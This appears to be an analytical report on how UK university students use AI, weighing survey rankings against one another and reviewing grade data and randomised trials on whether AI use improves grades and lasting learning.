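| Students who use AI for | UK | Saudi Arabia | All five countries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Research | 42% | 41% | 51% |
| Writing essays and assignments | 45% | 41% | 49% |
| Exam revision | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Time management | 48% | 38% | 44% |

UK students were below average on the two most common uses of AI and above average only on time management. In India, 59% of students used AI frequently for research and writing. British students could still have the highest overall share if they use AI for fewer purposes but more thoroughly, or if using a chatbot to plan the week counts as completing many tasks. Most readers would not quite take either meaning from a headline saying that the UK leads.

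### Different panels and different ways of answering

Country rankings also depend on who joins each country's panel. In the Edinburgh Napier survey, 59% of men and 44% of women used AI regularly, and international students relied on it most. A panel with more men or more international students would therefore report more use, even if no individual behaved differently.

A difference in the share of heavy AI users on each panel could easily produce a gap of a few points. If heavy users everywhere did 60% of their tasks with AI and light users did 40%, a panel with 40% heavy users would average 48%, which is the UK figure, and a panel with 20% heavy users would average 44%, which is the five-country average. Weighting would reduce the problem, if Censuswide applied it.

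People in different countries also use survey scales differently. Some groups agree more readily with any statement, which researchers call acquiescence, and some favour the ends of a scale while others stay near the middle. The Saudi answers may be an example. In Saudi Arabia, 91% of students and educators thought AI's effect on higher education was positive, and 83% thought it could improve assessment. But 80% also considered AI-assisted coursework cheating, 81% thought AI would make many degrees obsolete within a decade, and 83% feared that unregulated AI would damage the credibility of degrees. In the UK, 77% viewed AI's effect positively, 53% expected most degree programmes to become obsolete, and 55% feared for their credibility.

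Around 80% or more of Saudi respondents agreed with statements praising AI and with statements criticising it. They may sincerely believe that AI is both useful and dangerous, but acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey states, would produce the same pattern. This makes comparisons with the UK on these questions unreliable. The study-task share is less exposed to this bias because students gave an amount instead of agreeing with a statement. It would still be affected if students in one country tended to pick the middle of the range when unsure, and those in another preferred a low or high number.

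### Other international comparisons

The largest recent international survey, the Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), does not report the UK separately. The Council, a membership organisation for higher education institutions, surveyed 27,284 students and 18,114 teaching staff in 35 countries and found that 88% of students used AI in their learning. The share was 92% in Latin America, 85% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 78% in Asia and the Pacific, and 65% in the United States and Canada.

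Like Coursera, the Council's survey puts North America last, and the 20-point gap between it and the region containing the UK is much larger than sampling error could explain. The findings fit less well on Mexico, which is in the region with the most users in the Council's survey but has the least intensive use according to Coursera. Both can be true, because nearly everyone there might use AI a little. The Council's survey cannot show whether the UK is ahead of Saudi Arabia, since both are in the same region.

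The global survey also shows how the composition of a sample affects an average. It draws on Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education LATAM Survey 2026* (2026), which gathered more than 30,000 responses from 29 institutions. Latin America therefore appears to supply about two-thirds of the global responses. If each of the four regions counted equally, the global share of students using AI would be 80%, not 88%. This eight-point difference from weighting alone is twice the gap between the UK and Coursera's five-country average.

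The Council's results also suggest that students in different regions may not be equally candid about using AI. In the United States and Canada, 43% of students strongly disagreed that they would be disappointed if their institution prohibited AI, compared with 15% in the region that includes the UK. North American students were also the most worried about classmates misusing it. Where students think less of AI, some may use it less and others may be slower to admit using it. Either would lower the American figure in a survey, but only lower use would mean that British students use AI more.

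Data from Turnitin, the US company whose software many universities use to check submitted work, do not depend on students' answers, and they reverse the order of the UK and the US. In Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026), 19.4% of American submissions scored above 80% for AI writing. The figure was 9.8% in the UK and 10.2% in Australia, according to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026).

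Turnitin's score is an estimate made by software, and the comparison depends on which assignments universities in each country put through the software. The score also measures something much narrower than Coursera's question does. A student who uses AI for planning, reading and revision but writes her own essays would have a higher study-task share and a lower Turnitin score than one who uses AI only to write whole essays. Coursera's report describes American students' use of AI as unusually varied, with 7% using none and others using it for a large part of their work. The US could therefore have a lower average than the UK and still produce more essays written almost entirely by AI.

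Coursera's description of the UK as "highest of all countries surveyed" covers five countries, which Coursera chose. Australia was not among them, and it would be a plausible rival for first place. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) reports that Turnitin found some AI use in 53.6% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026. It also cites Anthropic figures showing that Australia leads the world in use of the Claude chatbot per person, and that coursework makes up a significant part of that use.

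Results from surveys within the UK differ by more than those of the countries in Coursera's ranking. HEPI found that 95% of students use AI, compared with 71% in the YouGov survey of over 2,300 students for Studiosity and 68% in the Edinburgh Napier survey. YouGov's *How are UK students really using AI* surveyed more than 1,000 home undergraduates and found that 66% had ever used AI for their degree and 33% did so at least weekly. These surveys differ in their dates, their wording and the students they reached, and such differences can separate two UK results by almost 30 points. A lead of three or four points over another country is therefore too small to establish that UK students use AI the most. The ten-point gap with the United States is better supported, mainly because the Digital Education Council found a gap in the same direction.

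## What UK students use AI for

Coursera found that in October 2025, FE News reported, between 42% and 48% of UK students used AI for each of four tasks: time management, writing, exam revision and research.

Students who tick the same box may be using AI in very different ways. Coursera's writing category includes organising thoughts, brainstorming, proofreading and refining style, but a student who had AI produce a whole essay would tick it too. A student who uses AI for revision might have it set questions until she can answer them all, or might read its notes on lectures she missed.

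According to Coursera's *AI in higher education report 2026* (2026), a summary on the company's blog, students report that AI is enhancing their learning and not replacing traditional study methods. The report cites a list of uses in the five countries and the finding that 63% of students use AI for less than half of their tasks, but neither supports the claim. A student who uses AI for a third of her tasks may have stopped doing the reading and writing for those tasks.

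### Uses in assessed work

HEPI asks about narrower uses in its annual survey. For the latest edition, the polling firm Savanta questioned 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025, two months after Coursera's fieldwork. HEPI weighted the answers by gender, type of institution and year of study, and gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. Kortext, which sponsored the survey, sells AI study products to universities, and one answer option named it as an example of a tool for summarising textbooks.

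*Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) reported that the share of students using AI for assessed work rose from 53% to 88% in a year. HEPI's 2026 report gives 89% for that survey, its second, and 94% for its third. Between the first two surveys, HEPI changed pollster from the admissions service UCAS to Savanta. It has also added answer options each year, which gives students more ways to count as users. Use certainly spread, but these changes may explain some of the increase.

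The table shows what students said they had done, and what they thought acceptable, when preparing assessed work.

| Use of AI for assessed work | Had done it, 2025 report | Had done it, 2026 report | Thought it acceptable, 2026 report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Explain concepts | 58% | 61% | 58% |
| Summarise an article | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| Suggest research ideas | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| Structure thoughts | 39% | 39% | 43% |
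| Search the internet | not asked | 36% | 39% |
| Generate text, then edit it before including it | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Generate text and edit it with a digital tool | 18% | 17% | 22% |
| Generate images, audio or other media | not asked | 13% | 18% |
| Put AI text directly into the work | 8% | 12% | 15% |

HEPI asked what students had "ever" done, so these figures do not show how often they did it. The rise from 8% to 12% in direct use of AI text is slightly more than chance would usually produce, and the figure in the first survey was 3%. However, HEPI's *Policy Note 61* (2025), the full version of Freeman's report, gave the earlier share as 18%, not 8%, which would mean that direct use has fallen. HEPI may have attached the 18% to the wrong answer in 2025, because the 2026 report gives it as the earlier figure for text edited with a digital tool.

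The share of students generating text with AI for any purpose, including jobs and hobbies, fell from 64% to 56%. HEPI suggests that students may be switching to more specialised tools. Pasting AI text into coursework could still have risen, because the question about generating text covered only the current academic year, and about one term had passed by December.

Surveys differ widely on how many students use AI, but less on the main uses. Among the 66% of home undergraduates who told YouGov they had used AI for their degree, 81% had asked it to explain concepts and 69% to summarise sources. That is about 53% and 46% of all students, compared with 61% and 49% in HEPI's survey. Much of the gap between YouGov's 66% and HEPI's 94% therefore seems to come from light users, who might tell YouGov they don't use AI for their degree but still tick "search the internet" on HEPI's list.

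YouGov found that 13% of all students had used AI to create sections of graded work, 8% to create a whole piece that they then edited, and 3% to create a whole piece that they submitted unedited. These groups overlap and together make up 15% of students.

The largest UK survey gives a lower figure for AI use in learning. *A decade of digital insights*, a blog post from Jisc, the UK's education technology agency, says 44% of higher education students reported using AI in their learning activities in 2025/26, twice the share two years earlier. More than 13,000 students responded, and 64% used AI for accessibility or productivity. The University of Leeds' *Record-high ratings for digital learning at Leeds* reports that 47% of the 3,517 students who took Jisc's survey there in October 2025 said they used AI tools. Some students may take "learning activities" to mean work set in class, and not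 count using a chatbot at home to explain their notes.

### Two checks on the 48% figure

In a question similar to Coursera's, HEPI asked students how they typically combine AI with traditional sources, meaning anything without AI, such as textbooks, webpages and lecture notes. Thirteen per cent mostly used traditional sources, 21% used both but traditional sources more, 29% used the two equally, 29% used both but AI more, and 8% mostly used AI. In total, 34% leaned towards traditional sources and 37% towards AI.

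If these five answers mean that AI supplies 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of what a student draws on, the average is (0.13 × 10) + (0.21 × 30) + (0.29 × 50) + (0.29 × 70) + (0.08 × 90), or about 50%. This is close to Coursera's 48%, but the match is weak evidence because the five percentages are guesses, and any evenly spaced set centred on 50 would give a similar average. The answers do confirm that heavy use is common, since two-thirds of students rely on AI at least as much as on everything else. They cannot confirm the share of tasks, because a student's sources are only part of her work. Nor can they confirm the doubling, because HEPI had not asked the question before.

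A more direct check gives a lower figure. Greenberg's *How Are UK Uni Students Using AI?* describes a September poll of 500 UK university students by the price-comparison site Uswitch. Those who had tried AI estimated how much of their academic work was AI-assisted: 1% said none, 36% said 1–20%, 35% said 21–40%, 18% said 41–60%, 7% said 61–80% and 3% said 81–100%. Using the middle of each band, the average is 31%. It would be only 41% even if every student were at the top of their band, and including students who had never tried AI would lower it.

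"AI-assisted" is also, if anything, a broader description than "completed with AI", so it should have produced a higher figure. In Uswitch's sample, 31% used AI for essays or assignments, compared with 45% in Coursera's. The two polls may have reached different kinds of student, and the answer bands could have influenced what people chose. Still, the Uswitch result gives good reason to suspect that 48% is too high.

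### One essay from brief to final edit

Suppose a history student has three weeks to write 2,500 words on why Britain left the gold standard in 1931. She can use AI at every stage, and how much she learns depends on what she still does herself. In *Trained to stop learning* (2026), a study by the UK higher education news site Wonkhe, students described many of the choices she faces.

A student starting an essay begins with the question and the marking criteria. She can ask AI to explain what a criterion means, which leaves the thinking to her, or to turn the criteria into a ready-made outline. In Wonkhe's *Appendix* (2026), a second-year history student describes asking Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, what the answer to an essay question should look like and then writing around its reply. The student did not think they had learned anything.

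AI lets students refine a search for sources in conversation, which one humanities student told Wonkhe was an advantage over library search. She still checked that every source was real and built her own argument. Checking is essential, as 47% of students who use AI for their degree told YouGov they often notice it making things up. A history student who accepts the first six articles AI suggests also misses practice in deciding which historians matter.

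With reading, it is harder to tell whether AI is helping students or doing the work for them. *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) contrasted a student who used AI to summarise dense readings and draft outlines, leaving time for critical analysis, with one who wrote, "I'm not using my brain at all." A reader commented that a colleague thought the first sounded like a fancy version of the second, and Stephenson called this a good challenge. If the history student reads an article and asks AI to explain how a fixed exchange rate worked, she has still followed the historian's reasoning. If she reads only a summary, she may know two historians' conclusions but not enough of their evidence to choose between them.

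Next she plans the essay. An English literature student told Wonkhe that she does the reading, works out her points and then asks ChatGPT what order to put them in. Wonkhe treats this as help with structure that doesn't affect the intellectual content. But in the additional analysis, a history student recalls working out the argument of a dissertation only while putting the points in order, and Wonkhe concludes that such sense-making "is itself the learning". The second view is more convincing for this essay, because deciding whether the run on the pound or the government's budget crisis comes first is partly deciding which one caused the other.

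At the drafting stage, AI might turn a student's detailed notes into paragraphs. She would have done the research, but not found out whether she could explain it. If AI wrote from the question alone, she would have done neither. Researchers call this cognitive offloading, which means giving a tool the reading, reasoning or writing that a student would have learned from doing. A finance postgraduate with an average mark of 80% told Wonkhe that on modules they disliked, they only checked AI's work for errors, bias and anything else that might lower the grade.

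Finally, she edits. AI can correct her spelling without changing her argument, or rewrite a paragraph so heavily that it makes a different point. She can also use AI for practice marking. One computing student gave ChatGPT a finished report and the marking criteria, asked it to identify gaps, and said his marks improved. The history student would learn more from this kind of feedback if she fixed the gaps herself.

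If she counted these six stages as six tasks and used AI only to write the draft, she would have used AI for 17% of her study tasks. If she wrote the draft herself and asked AI for advice at the other five stages, the share would be 83%, although she would probably have done more of the learning herself.

### Why students use AI to learn or to produce

Wonkhe surveyed 1,055 students at 52 institutions through students' unions that subscribe to its services, and weighted the results by gender and level of study. It also held focus groups in February and March 2026 with course and department representatives, who are probably more engaged than most students. AI use was much lower than in HEPI's survey. Dickinson (2026) reports in *Trained to stop learning*, a slide deck on the research, that 51% of students who strongly agreed that they belonged to a community at university did not use AI for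 assessments, compared with 33% of those who strongly disagreed.

Students described using AI as a search engine, an organiser of ideas, a debugging partner, a tutor, a substitute for knowledge their course wrongly assumed they had, and a way to produce work faster. Wonkhe considers only the last a real concern for academic integrity. Students often switched between these uses, even within one assignment, depending on their interest, time pressure and how clear the instructions were.

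An upcoming exam may also affect how students use AI. *An accountability moment is what makes AI work for learning* (Dickinson and Marshall, 2026) compares two students at the same university. A maths student with an exam ahead said she needed to do her own assignment, while a computing student assessed only by coursework had used AI to structure hers on "autopilot". Dickinson and Marshall attribute the difference to the exam, but the two also studied different subjects and may have had different habits. A biomedical science student's account to Wonkhe is more useful because it compares one person's behaviour across modules. When an exam is coming, this student has AI explain the material and set quizzes, and argues with it, but just wants its help to finish coursework.

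Boredom also seems to matter. Among students who rarely found their course stimulating, 74% used AI for assessed work, compared with 57% of those who very often did, according to Wonkhe. The first group was also more likely to use it for drafting and writing (14% compared with 6%) and for planning and brainstorming (34% compared with 23%). A dull course may push students towards AI, but leaving the work to AI may also make the course duller for them.

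Wonkhe also used a statistical method to sort students with similar answers into four groups. Two of the groups used AI at the same rate, but 71% of students in one were very confident that they understood their own work, compared with 15% in the other. Wonkhe believes students in the first group mostly use AI to extend what they can already do, while those in the second mostly use it to make up for what they don't understand.

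The reasons students gave HEPI for using AI had more to do with finishing work than with learning. Forty-seven per cent were more likely to use AI because it improved the quality of their work, and 45% because it saved time. Only 19% said they learned more with AI, while 20% were less likely to use it because they would learn more without it. Thirty-eight per cent valued instant support, which could serve either purpose.

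### Subject, gender and background

Arts and humanities students are the most sceptical of AI. In HEPI's survey, 25% of them thought that AI content would get a good grade in their subject, compared with 42% of all students. Some creative students told Wonkhe that they refuse to use AI because it threatens the jobs they are training for. A software engineering student, however, saw analysing AI's code as part of the skill. The difference between subjects may be smaller among students who have taken up AI. In the Uswitch poll, 27% of science, technology and medical students and 26% of arts, humanities and education students used it daily, according to Greenberg.

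In the same poll, 35% of postgraduates used AI daily, compared with 21% of undergraduates. Studiosity (2025) found that 88% of international students had used AI for study tasks, compared with 60% of home students. HEPI's survey excludes postgraduates, and YouGov's excludes both postgraduates and international students.

Women use AI less than men, but surveys differ on the size of the gap. Wonkhe found a difference of more than 20 percentage points in use for assessed work, the largest between any demographic groups in its data, and it remained after controlling for other characteristics. HEPI found that 94% of students use AI for assessed work, so the gap in its results cannot exceed 12 points if there are equal numbers of men and women. HEPI did find that men still use AI more often, though the gap has narrowed. In Wonkhe's survey, 74% of the non-users who feared a competitive disadvantage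 were women.

Disabled students may depend on uses of AI that look like shortcuts when other students rely on them. A student with dyslexia told Wonkhe that she gave Copilot the learning outcomes for a 6,000-word dissertation, had it build a framework and wrote within that. She said the framework gave her the motivation to start, and she felt that she understood and remembered her work better. Students with ADHD also described AI as a way to begin projects and organise ideas.

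Better-off students are more likely to use some AI tools. In HEPI's survey, 59% of students generated text with AI if their household's main earner had a managerial, professional or other non-manual job, compared with 51% if the main earner did manual work or was unemployed. For writing computer code, the shares were 20% and 13%. HEPI doubts that cost is always the reason, because a free version of ChatGPT is available.

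Wonkhe found that what students use AI for also varies with their background. Students eligible for means-tested funding were nine percentage points less likely to use AI for assessed work. Those who did mostly used it to plan, structure and produce work, and 17% used it to understand concepts or materials, compared with 32% of students who were not eligible. Among students from private or grammar schools, 66% agreed that AI helped them learn more effectively, compared with 34% of those from other state schools and further education colleges.

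Some of these groups may be small. If 100 of Wonkhe's respondents had attended private or grammar schools, the 66% would have a margin of error of about nine points, which would still leave a wide gap. Students' circumstances may explain part of that gap. Among AI users eligible for bursaries, 40% said that deadlines and time pressure strongly influenced how they used AI, compared with 17% of other users. Students who work late shifts before a deadline have less time to ask AI for an explanation and then write the essay themselves.

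## Whether AI use raises grades and learning

In October 2025, 80% of UK students told Coursera that their grades had improved since using AI, including 43% who said they had improved significantly. A year earlier the shares were 52% and 8%, as FE News reported. The share reporting a smaller improvement fell from 44% to 37%, so all of the increase came from students who reported a significant one.

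### Why students' answers cannot show cause

Grades that improved "since using AI" did not necessarily improve because of it. Students normally get better at university work as they learn how to build an argument and what markers look for, so many would report higher marks over the same period without AI. For example, a student whose average rose from 57 to 62 after she started using ChatGPT would also have had another year of teaching, new modules and different markers.

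To estimate AI's effect, Coursera would have needed to compare students who use AI with similar students who don't. HEPI found that only 5% of UK undergraduates now use no AI, about 50 people in its sample, and they probably differ from other students in subject and attitude.

The rise since 2024 in the share of students reporting better grades does not show that AI raises grades, because more students were using AI by 2025. If Coursera asked all students, including the 21% who did not use AI in 2024, then 66% of users reported better grades that year. The same rate among the 97% who used AI in 2025 would give 64% of all students. Wider use alone could therefore account for 12 points of the 28-point rise.

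Nobody checked the answers against transcripts, and students could have been thinking of one essay or a whole year's average. A small classroom experiment shows that such impressions can be only loosely related to results. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, a university lecturer describes a semester in which some students could use AI and others could not. The students with AI felt more confident and thought it had improved their homework grades, but the two groups expected similar grades for the course.

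### Degree results since ChatGPT

The latest official results for the whole UK cover the 2024/25 academic year and appear in *Higher Education Student Statistics* (2026) from HESA, the agency that collects universities' data. Universities awarded 476,530 first degrees (mostly bachelor's degrees), and 30% of these were first-class. That share was up one percentage point from the year before, according to Accommodation for Students' *New statistics for 2024/25 academic year show overall decrease in student numbers*.

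Suppose that graduates' final averages have a standard deviation of seven marks and that 30% of graduates reach the 70 needed for a first. If 80% of graduates, matching Coursera's figure, gained only two marks, the share of firsts would rise to about 38%. The actual share did not rise by nearly that much in 2024/25. However, that year's graduates had finished before Coursera's second survey, and a degree average usually covers several years' work, including exams.

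Universities also change how generously they mark work and classify degrees, sometimes by more than AI could plausibly have changed students' work. In England, the share of firsts fell from 37.4% in 2020-21 to 32.8% in 2021-22, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to BBC News' *Top degrees fall for the first time in a decade*. Universities UK, which represents 140 institutions, said its members were reversing increases from the pandemic.

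The share of students in England gaining top degrees kept falling after the release. The Office for Students' *Sector level analysis of degree classifications over time* reports that 77.2% of full-time students from the UK gained a first or 2:1 in 2023-24, less than in 2021-22. The regulator also estimates the share of top degrees that changes in the student population since 2010-11 cannot explain. That share fell too, and in its *Proportion of first class degrees falls for third consecutive year*, Jean Arnold, the regulator's deputy director of quality, credited universities' efforts to keep classifications credible. This tightening could hide any boost from AI, so neither the fall nor the one-point rise is good evidence of how AI affected students.

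Grades can also be compared across subjects, some of which rely on exams much more than others. Pflanz's *Subject to change*, a HEPI report from November 2026, found that the share of firsts rose from 20.6% to 27.8% between 2015 and 2025. (HESA's figure of 30% probably differs because it covers a different group of graduates.) The combined share of firsts and 2:1s rose by more than ten percentage points in computing, creative arts and applied sciences, but by less than three in highly quantitative sciences. Pflanz attributes part of the difference to exams, which typically decide at least 90% of the mark in core maths and physics modules at the research-intensive Russell Group universities.

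But most of that decade came before ChatGPT. Coursework-heavy subjects were already awarding more top degrees, so a continued rise after 2022 would not show that AI was responsible. A convincing study would have to show that the gap widened faster once students had AI.

### Marks with AI, marks without it and lasting knowledge

Even a proven rise in grades would not show that students had learned more. AI can affect a student's mark on work done with its help, their mark on a later test taken without it, and what they still know months afterwards. It can raise one of these while lowering another.

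A statistics student with a weekly problem sheet normally has to decide which method fits a problem, try it, notice that the result makes no sense and find her mistake. If she pastes the problem into a chatbot, it can do all four steps, and her mark for the sheet may rise from, say, 60 to 85. But this is a harmful form of cognitive offloading, because she has handed over the work that would have taught her to solve the next problem. In the exam she has to choose a method herself, with less practice than a classmate who did the sheet unaided and scored 60.

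Reading the chatbot's solution doesn't fully replace that practice. Each step may look obvious as she reads it, and she can easily believe she could have produced it herself. A high mark on the sheet then reinforces that belief. If she decides she understands the topic and revises something else, using AI has lowered her exam mark through both the missed practice and the misplaced confidence.

Offloading work to a tool is harmless when the task was not meant to teach that work. A student learning to interpret a regression loses little by letting software do the arithmetic. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, distinguishes AI use that replaces the effort through which a skill develops from use that supports that effort and leaves the central challenge to the student. The same request can fall into either category. A history student who asks AI to fix an essay's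 grammar loses little, but a student of English as a foreign language may miss the practice the exercise was meant to provide.

AI can also raise all three outcomes. The statistics student could attempt the problem, ask the AI why her answer is wrong, correct it, and request two similar problems to do unaided. Fixing the error would improve her sheet, practising choosing a method would improve her exam mark, and having to recall and use the method several times would make her more likely to remember it.

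A grade alone doesn't show whether a student who used AI learned the material. Students seem aware that AI can hinder learning, at least in writing. In the survey by Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 92% of Dartmouth undergraduates agreed that AI use harms writing skills. These are opinions, and measuring the harm requires a test that students take without AI.

### Coursework and supervised exams

The largest recent study of grades before and after ChatGPT uses data from a public university in Texas. Igor Chirikov, of the University of California, Berkeley, analysed 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses from every autumn between 2018 and 2025. He used a language model to list the tasks required in each course's syllabus from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. He considered a course more exposed to AI if more of its tasks involved writing or coding.

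Chirikov then compared how grades changed in more and less exposed courses, a method called difference-in-differences. Grades in the two groups moved together up to 2022, when the share of A grades averaged 44% across all courses. Afterwards, that share grew by 13 percentage points more in the more exposed courses than in the less exposed ones.

In his model, the 13 points are the difference between a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks and a course with none. Such tasks made up 24% of the average course. They made up 36% of a course a quarter of the way down the exposure ranking and 6% of one three-quarters of the way down, which implies a difference of about four points in the share of As. Most of the change was near the top of the scale, where A-minus and B-plus grades became less common. The share of Ds and Fs did not change measurably.

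Chirikov then tested more directly whether AI had improved learning, by comparing exposed courses that relied on homework with those that relied on exams. If it had, grades should have risen in both. Where homework counted for no more than about 30% of the grade, the effect of exposure on the share of As was about two points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Where homework counted for more, the effect was 16 points larger. There was no such rise in courses with many oral presentations, which AI is worse at doing for a student.

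He concludes that AI was replacing students' effort in unsupervised work, and that AI-assisted work was earning marks that no longer reflected their skills. The evidence is strong but indirect. He had only one final grade per student and course, not separate marks for homework and exams, and he did not know who had used AI. Instructors in homework-heavy writing courses could also have graded more generously after 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI, although it is hard to see why only they would have.

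Chirikov also describes a 2025 study by Hausman and colleagues at an Israeli university. They compared the same students' results in courses assessed at home and in class, before and after ChatGPT's release. Grades rose and bunched together in the courses assessed at home. Because the study followed the same students, the result can't be explained by stronger students choosing different courses. Chirikov notes, however, that the two types of course may also differ in how they are taught, and may have adapted differently to the return from online teaching after the pandemic.

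An earlier, smaller study, *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* (2024), compares students' marks in a US programming course that introduced AI tutors with those of the previous year's class. Marks differed on small coursework exercises worth 4.5% of the final grade, but did not differ significantly on the final exam. The students were not randomly assigned, so the classes may have differed from the start.

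All three studies found the change in coursework and little or none in supervised exams. None took place in the UK, where coursework often makes up more of a degree than in Texas. A British university could run a closer test because it has separate coursework and exam marks for the same students, going back well before 2022.

### Randomised trials in universities

In a randomised trial, researchers give AI to students chosen at random, so that those students do not differ systematically from the rest. They usually report the effect in standard deviations so they can compare tests with different scales. If marks in a module have a standard deviation of ten, an effect of 0.3 is worth three marks and would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 62% of it.

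The most discouraging university result is from Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in autumn 2025. They randomly chose half of the instructors to add a study assistant to their course pages. The assistant was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor selected. Barshay (2026) reported in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the university was considering the assistant for all 40,000 of its students.

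Access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among groups taking the same course. Across all courses, it lowered them by 0.29 standard deviations, though the evidence for this was weaker. Students with access also took part 0.90 standard deviations less in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignment submissions, and were active on the course site on fewer days. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

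The students made little use of the assistant as a tutor. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% for feedback on their own work. The software had a tutor mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of term.

It is hard to blame the assistant for the lower grades because so few students used it. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those did so only once. If the whole fall of 0.29 standard deviations came from those users, they would have lost an average of 1.9 standard deviations each (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. A few questions to a chatbot could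 hardly have that large an effect.

The assistant might have affected non-users indirectly, for instance if instructors answered fewer questions themselves. A chance difference between the two groups of instructors is at least as plausible, because with only 30 of them, a few strict markers could change the result. Bartanen considers the size of the effect implausible enough to dismiss the findings. They are still decent evidence that adding a chatbot to a course page does not by itself raise grades. The trial cannot show how heavy AI use affects students, especially since those without the assistant could still use ChatGPT.

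A larger trial published in November 2026 had nearly the opposite result. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) worked with 55 classes and 7,200 students over three semesters. They invited instructors to design whatever AI help they thought would suit their students, provided technical support, and randomly assigned classes to introduce the help immediately or a term later. Instructors built coaching agents that replied with questions, practice tutors, simulations, and role-plays with AI characters.

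The researchers measured learning mainly through supervised written exams and left out classes whose exams allowed AI. They compared each class's change from earlier years with the change in classes still waiting. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when students were weighted equally and by 0.26 when classes were weighted equally. The first figure has a wide range of uncertainty, from 0.06 to 0.59. Students' engagement and course ratings did not change detectably.

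Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had earlier co-authored the best-known evidence that AI can harm learning, so the new result did not come only from enthusiasts. However, the instructors with AI had also rethought how they taught, and the waiting classes did not get a comparable redesign without AI. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the instructors' extra attention. Nearly all the courses were in applied science, technology or mathematics, so the effect on a history or law degree is unknown.

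Shorter experiments give tighter control over what students do. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay in supervised sessions. Some used ordinary AI tools and others had none. Those who used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and the gain remained a week later. AI use made little difference to the quality of their essays.

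*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 university students in Germany prepared for an exam and were paid for good results. One group had only the textbook material, another could use an AI tutor after reading on its own, and the third had unrestricted access to the tutor. On a test without AI, the two tutor groups combined scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than the textbook group, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 higher.

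Teaching students how to use AI may also help. *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, describes an experiment in Chile in which guidance encouraged students to use an AI course assistant to check their assumptions and find mistakes in their reasoning. Their final exam results improved by 0.22 standard deviations. The gains came from questions that required a worked answer, not multiple choice, and the students more often had the assistant take them through a problem step by step.

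| University trial | What some students received | Effect on results, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---:|
| Liu and colleagues | Chatbot on the course page | −0.37, final course grade |
| Li and colleagues | AI activities designed by their instructor | +0.26 to +0.32, mostly supervised exams |
| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary AI tools during one study session | +0.27, test without AI |
| Fischer and colleagues | AI tutor, after reading or unrestricted | +0.23 for both groups together, +0.34 for unrestricted access, test without AI |
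| J-PAL | Guidance on using a course assistant | +0.22, final exam |

The only negative result in the table is the only one based on overall course grades. Those can include homework and participation, so grades could have fallen because students submitted fewer assignments, even if they knew just as much. The positive results are limited evidence of lasting knowledge, because a week is a short time and none of the trials followed students into later modules.

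*StudentBench* (2026), another experiment, compared AI with human tutors. The researchers invited about 70,000 randomly selected students, mostly aged 18 to 23, and assigned those who took part to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The students then took a test based on the GRE, an exam for admission to postgraduate courses, mainly in the United States. The AI planned the lesson, taught by text and set practice problems. Its students improved as much as those with human tutors. This is encouraging about what current AI can do in a planned lesson, but asking AI for an essay outline is a very different use.

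### Evidence from schools and medical training

The best-known warning about AI and learning comes from a study of high-school maths. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues let some pupils practise with GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, and later tested them without it. Pupils did better on the practice work when they had AI. In the exam, however, those who had used it without restrictions scored 17% lower than those who had never had access, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. A version with safeguards that made it act more like a tutor largely avoided the harm.

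The experiment separates the outcomes that Coursera's question combines. After the practice sessions, the pupils with unrestricted access could truthfully have said that their marks had improved since using AI. The experiment is less useful for estimating the effect on UK students, who are older and mostly write essays and reports rather than solve short maths problems.

In August 2026, Oreopoulos and Low reported in *One Click Away* on a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy, an online learning platform. Pupils made small gains, which were about the same with or without the platform's AI tutor, and they seldom used the tutor. In June, Google DeepMind reported that in a trial in Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with a tutor based on its Gemini model raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress there. Stronger pupils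 gained most. DeepMind was testing its own company's product, which is a reason to want independent replication.

Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied a maths practice site called Goblins that a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 pupils. Teachers chose the problems and could set them for particular pupils. About half the pupils solved more than 50 problems over the year, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used the site less or not at all. Barshay notes that the study was not randomised, so the heavier users may have been more motivated.

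*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate maths experiment on what software should do when a learner makes a mistake. The experiment tested a rule that learners had to get three answers right in a row. More learners reached that target under the rule, but the rule did not by itself improve their results on a later test. Later results were most promising when the rule was combined with AI tutoring, although the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material the learners had practised.

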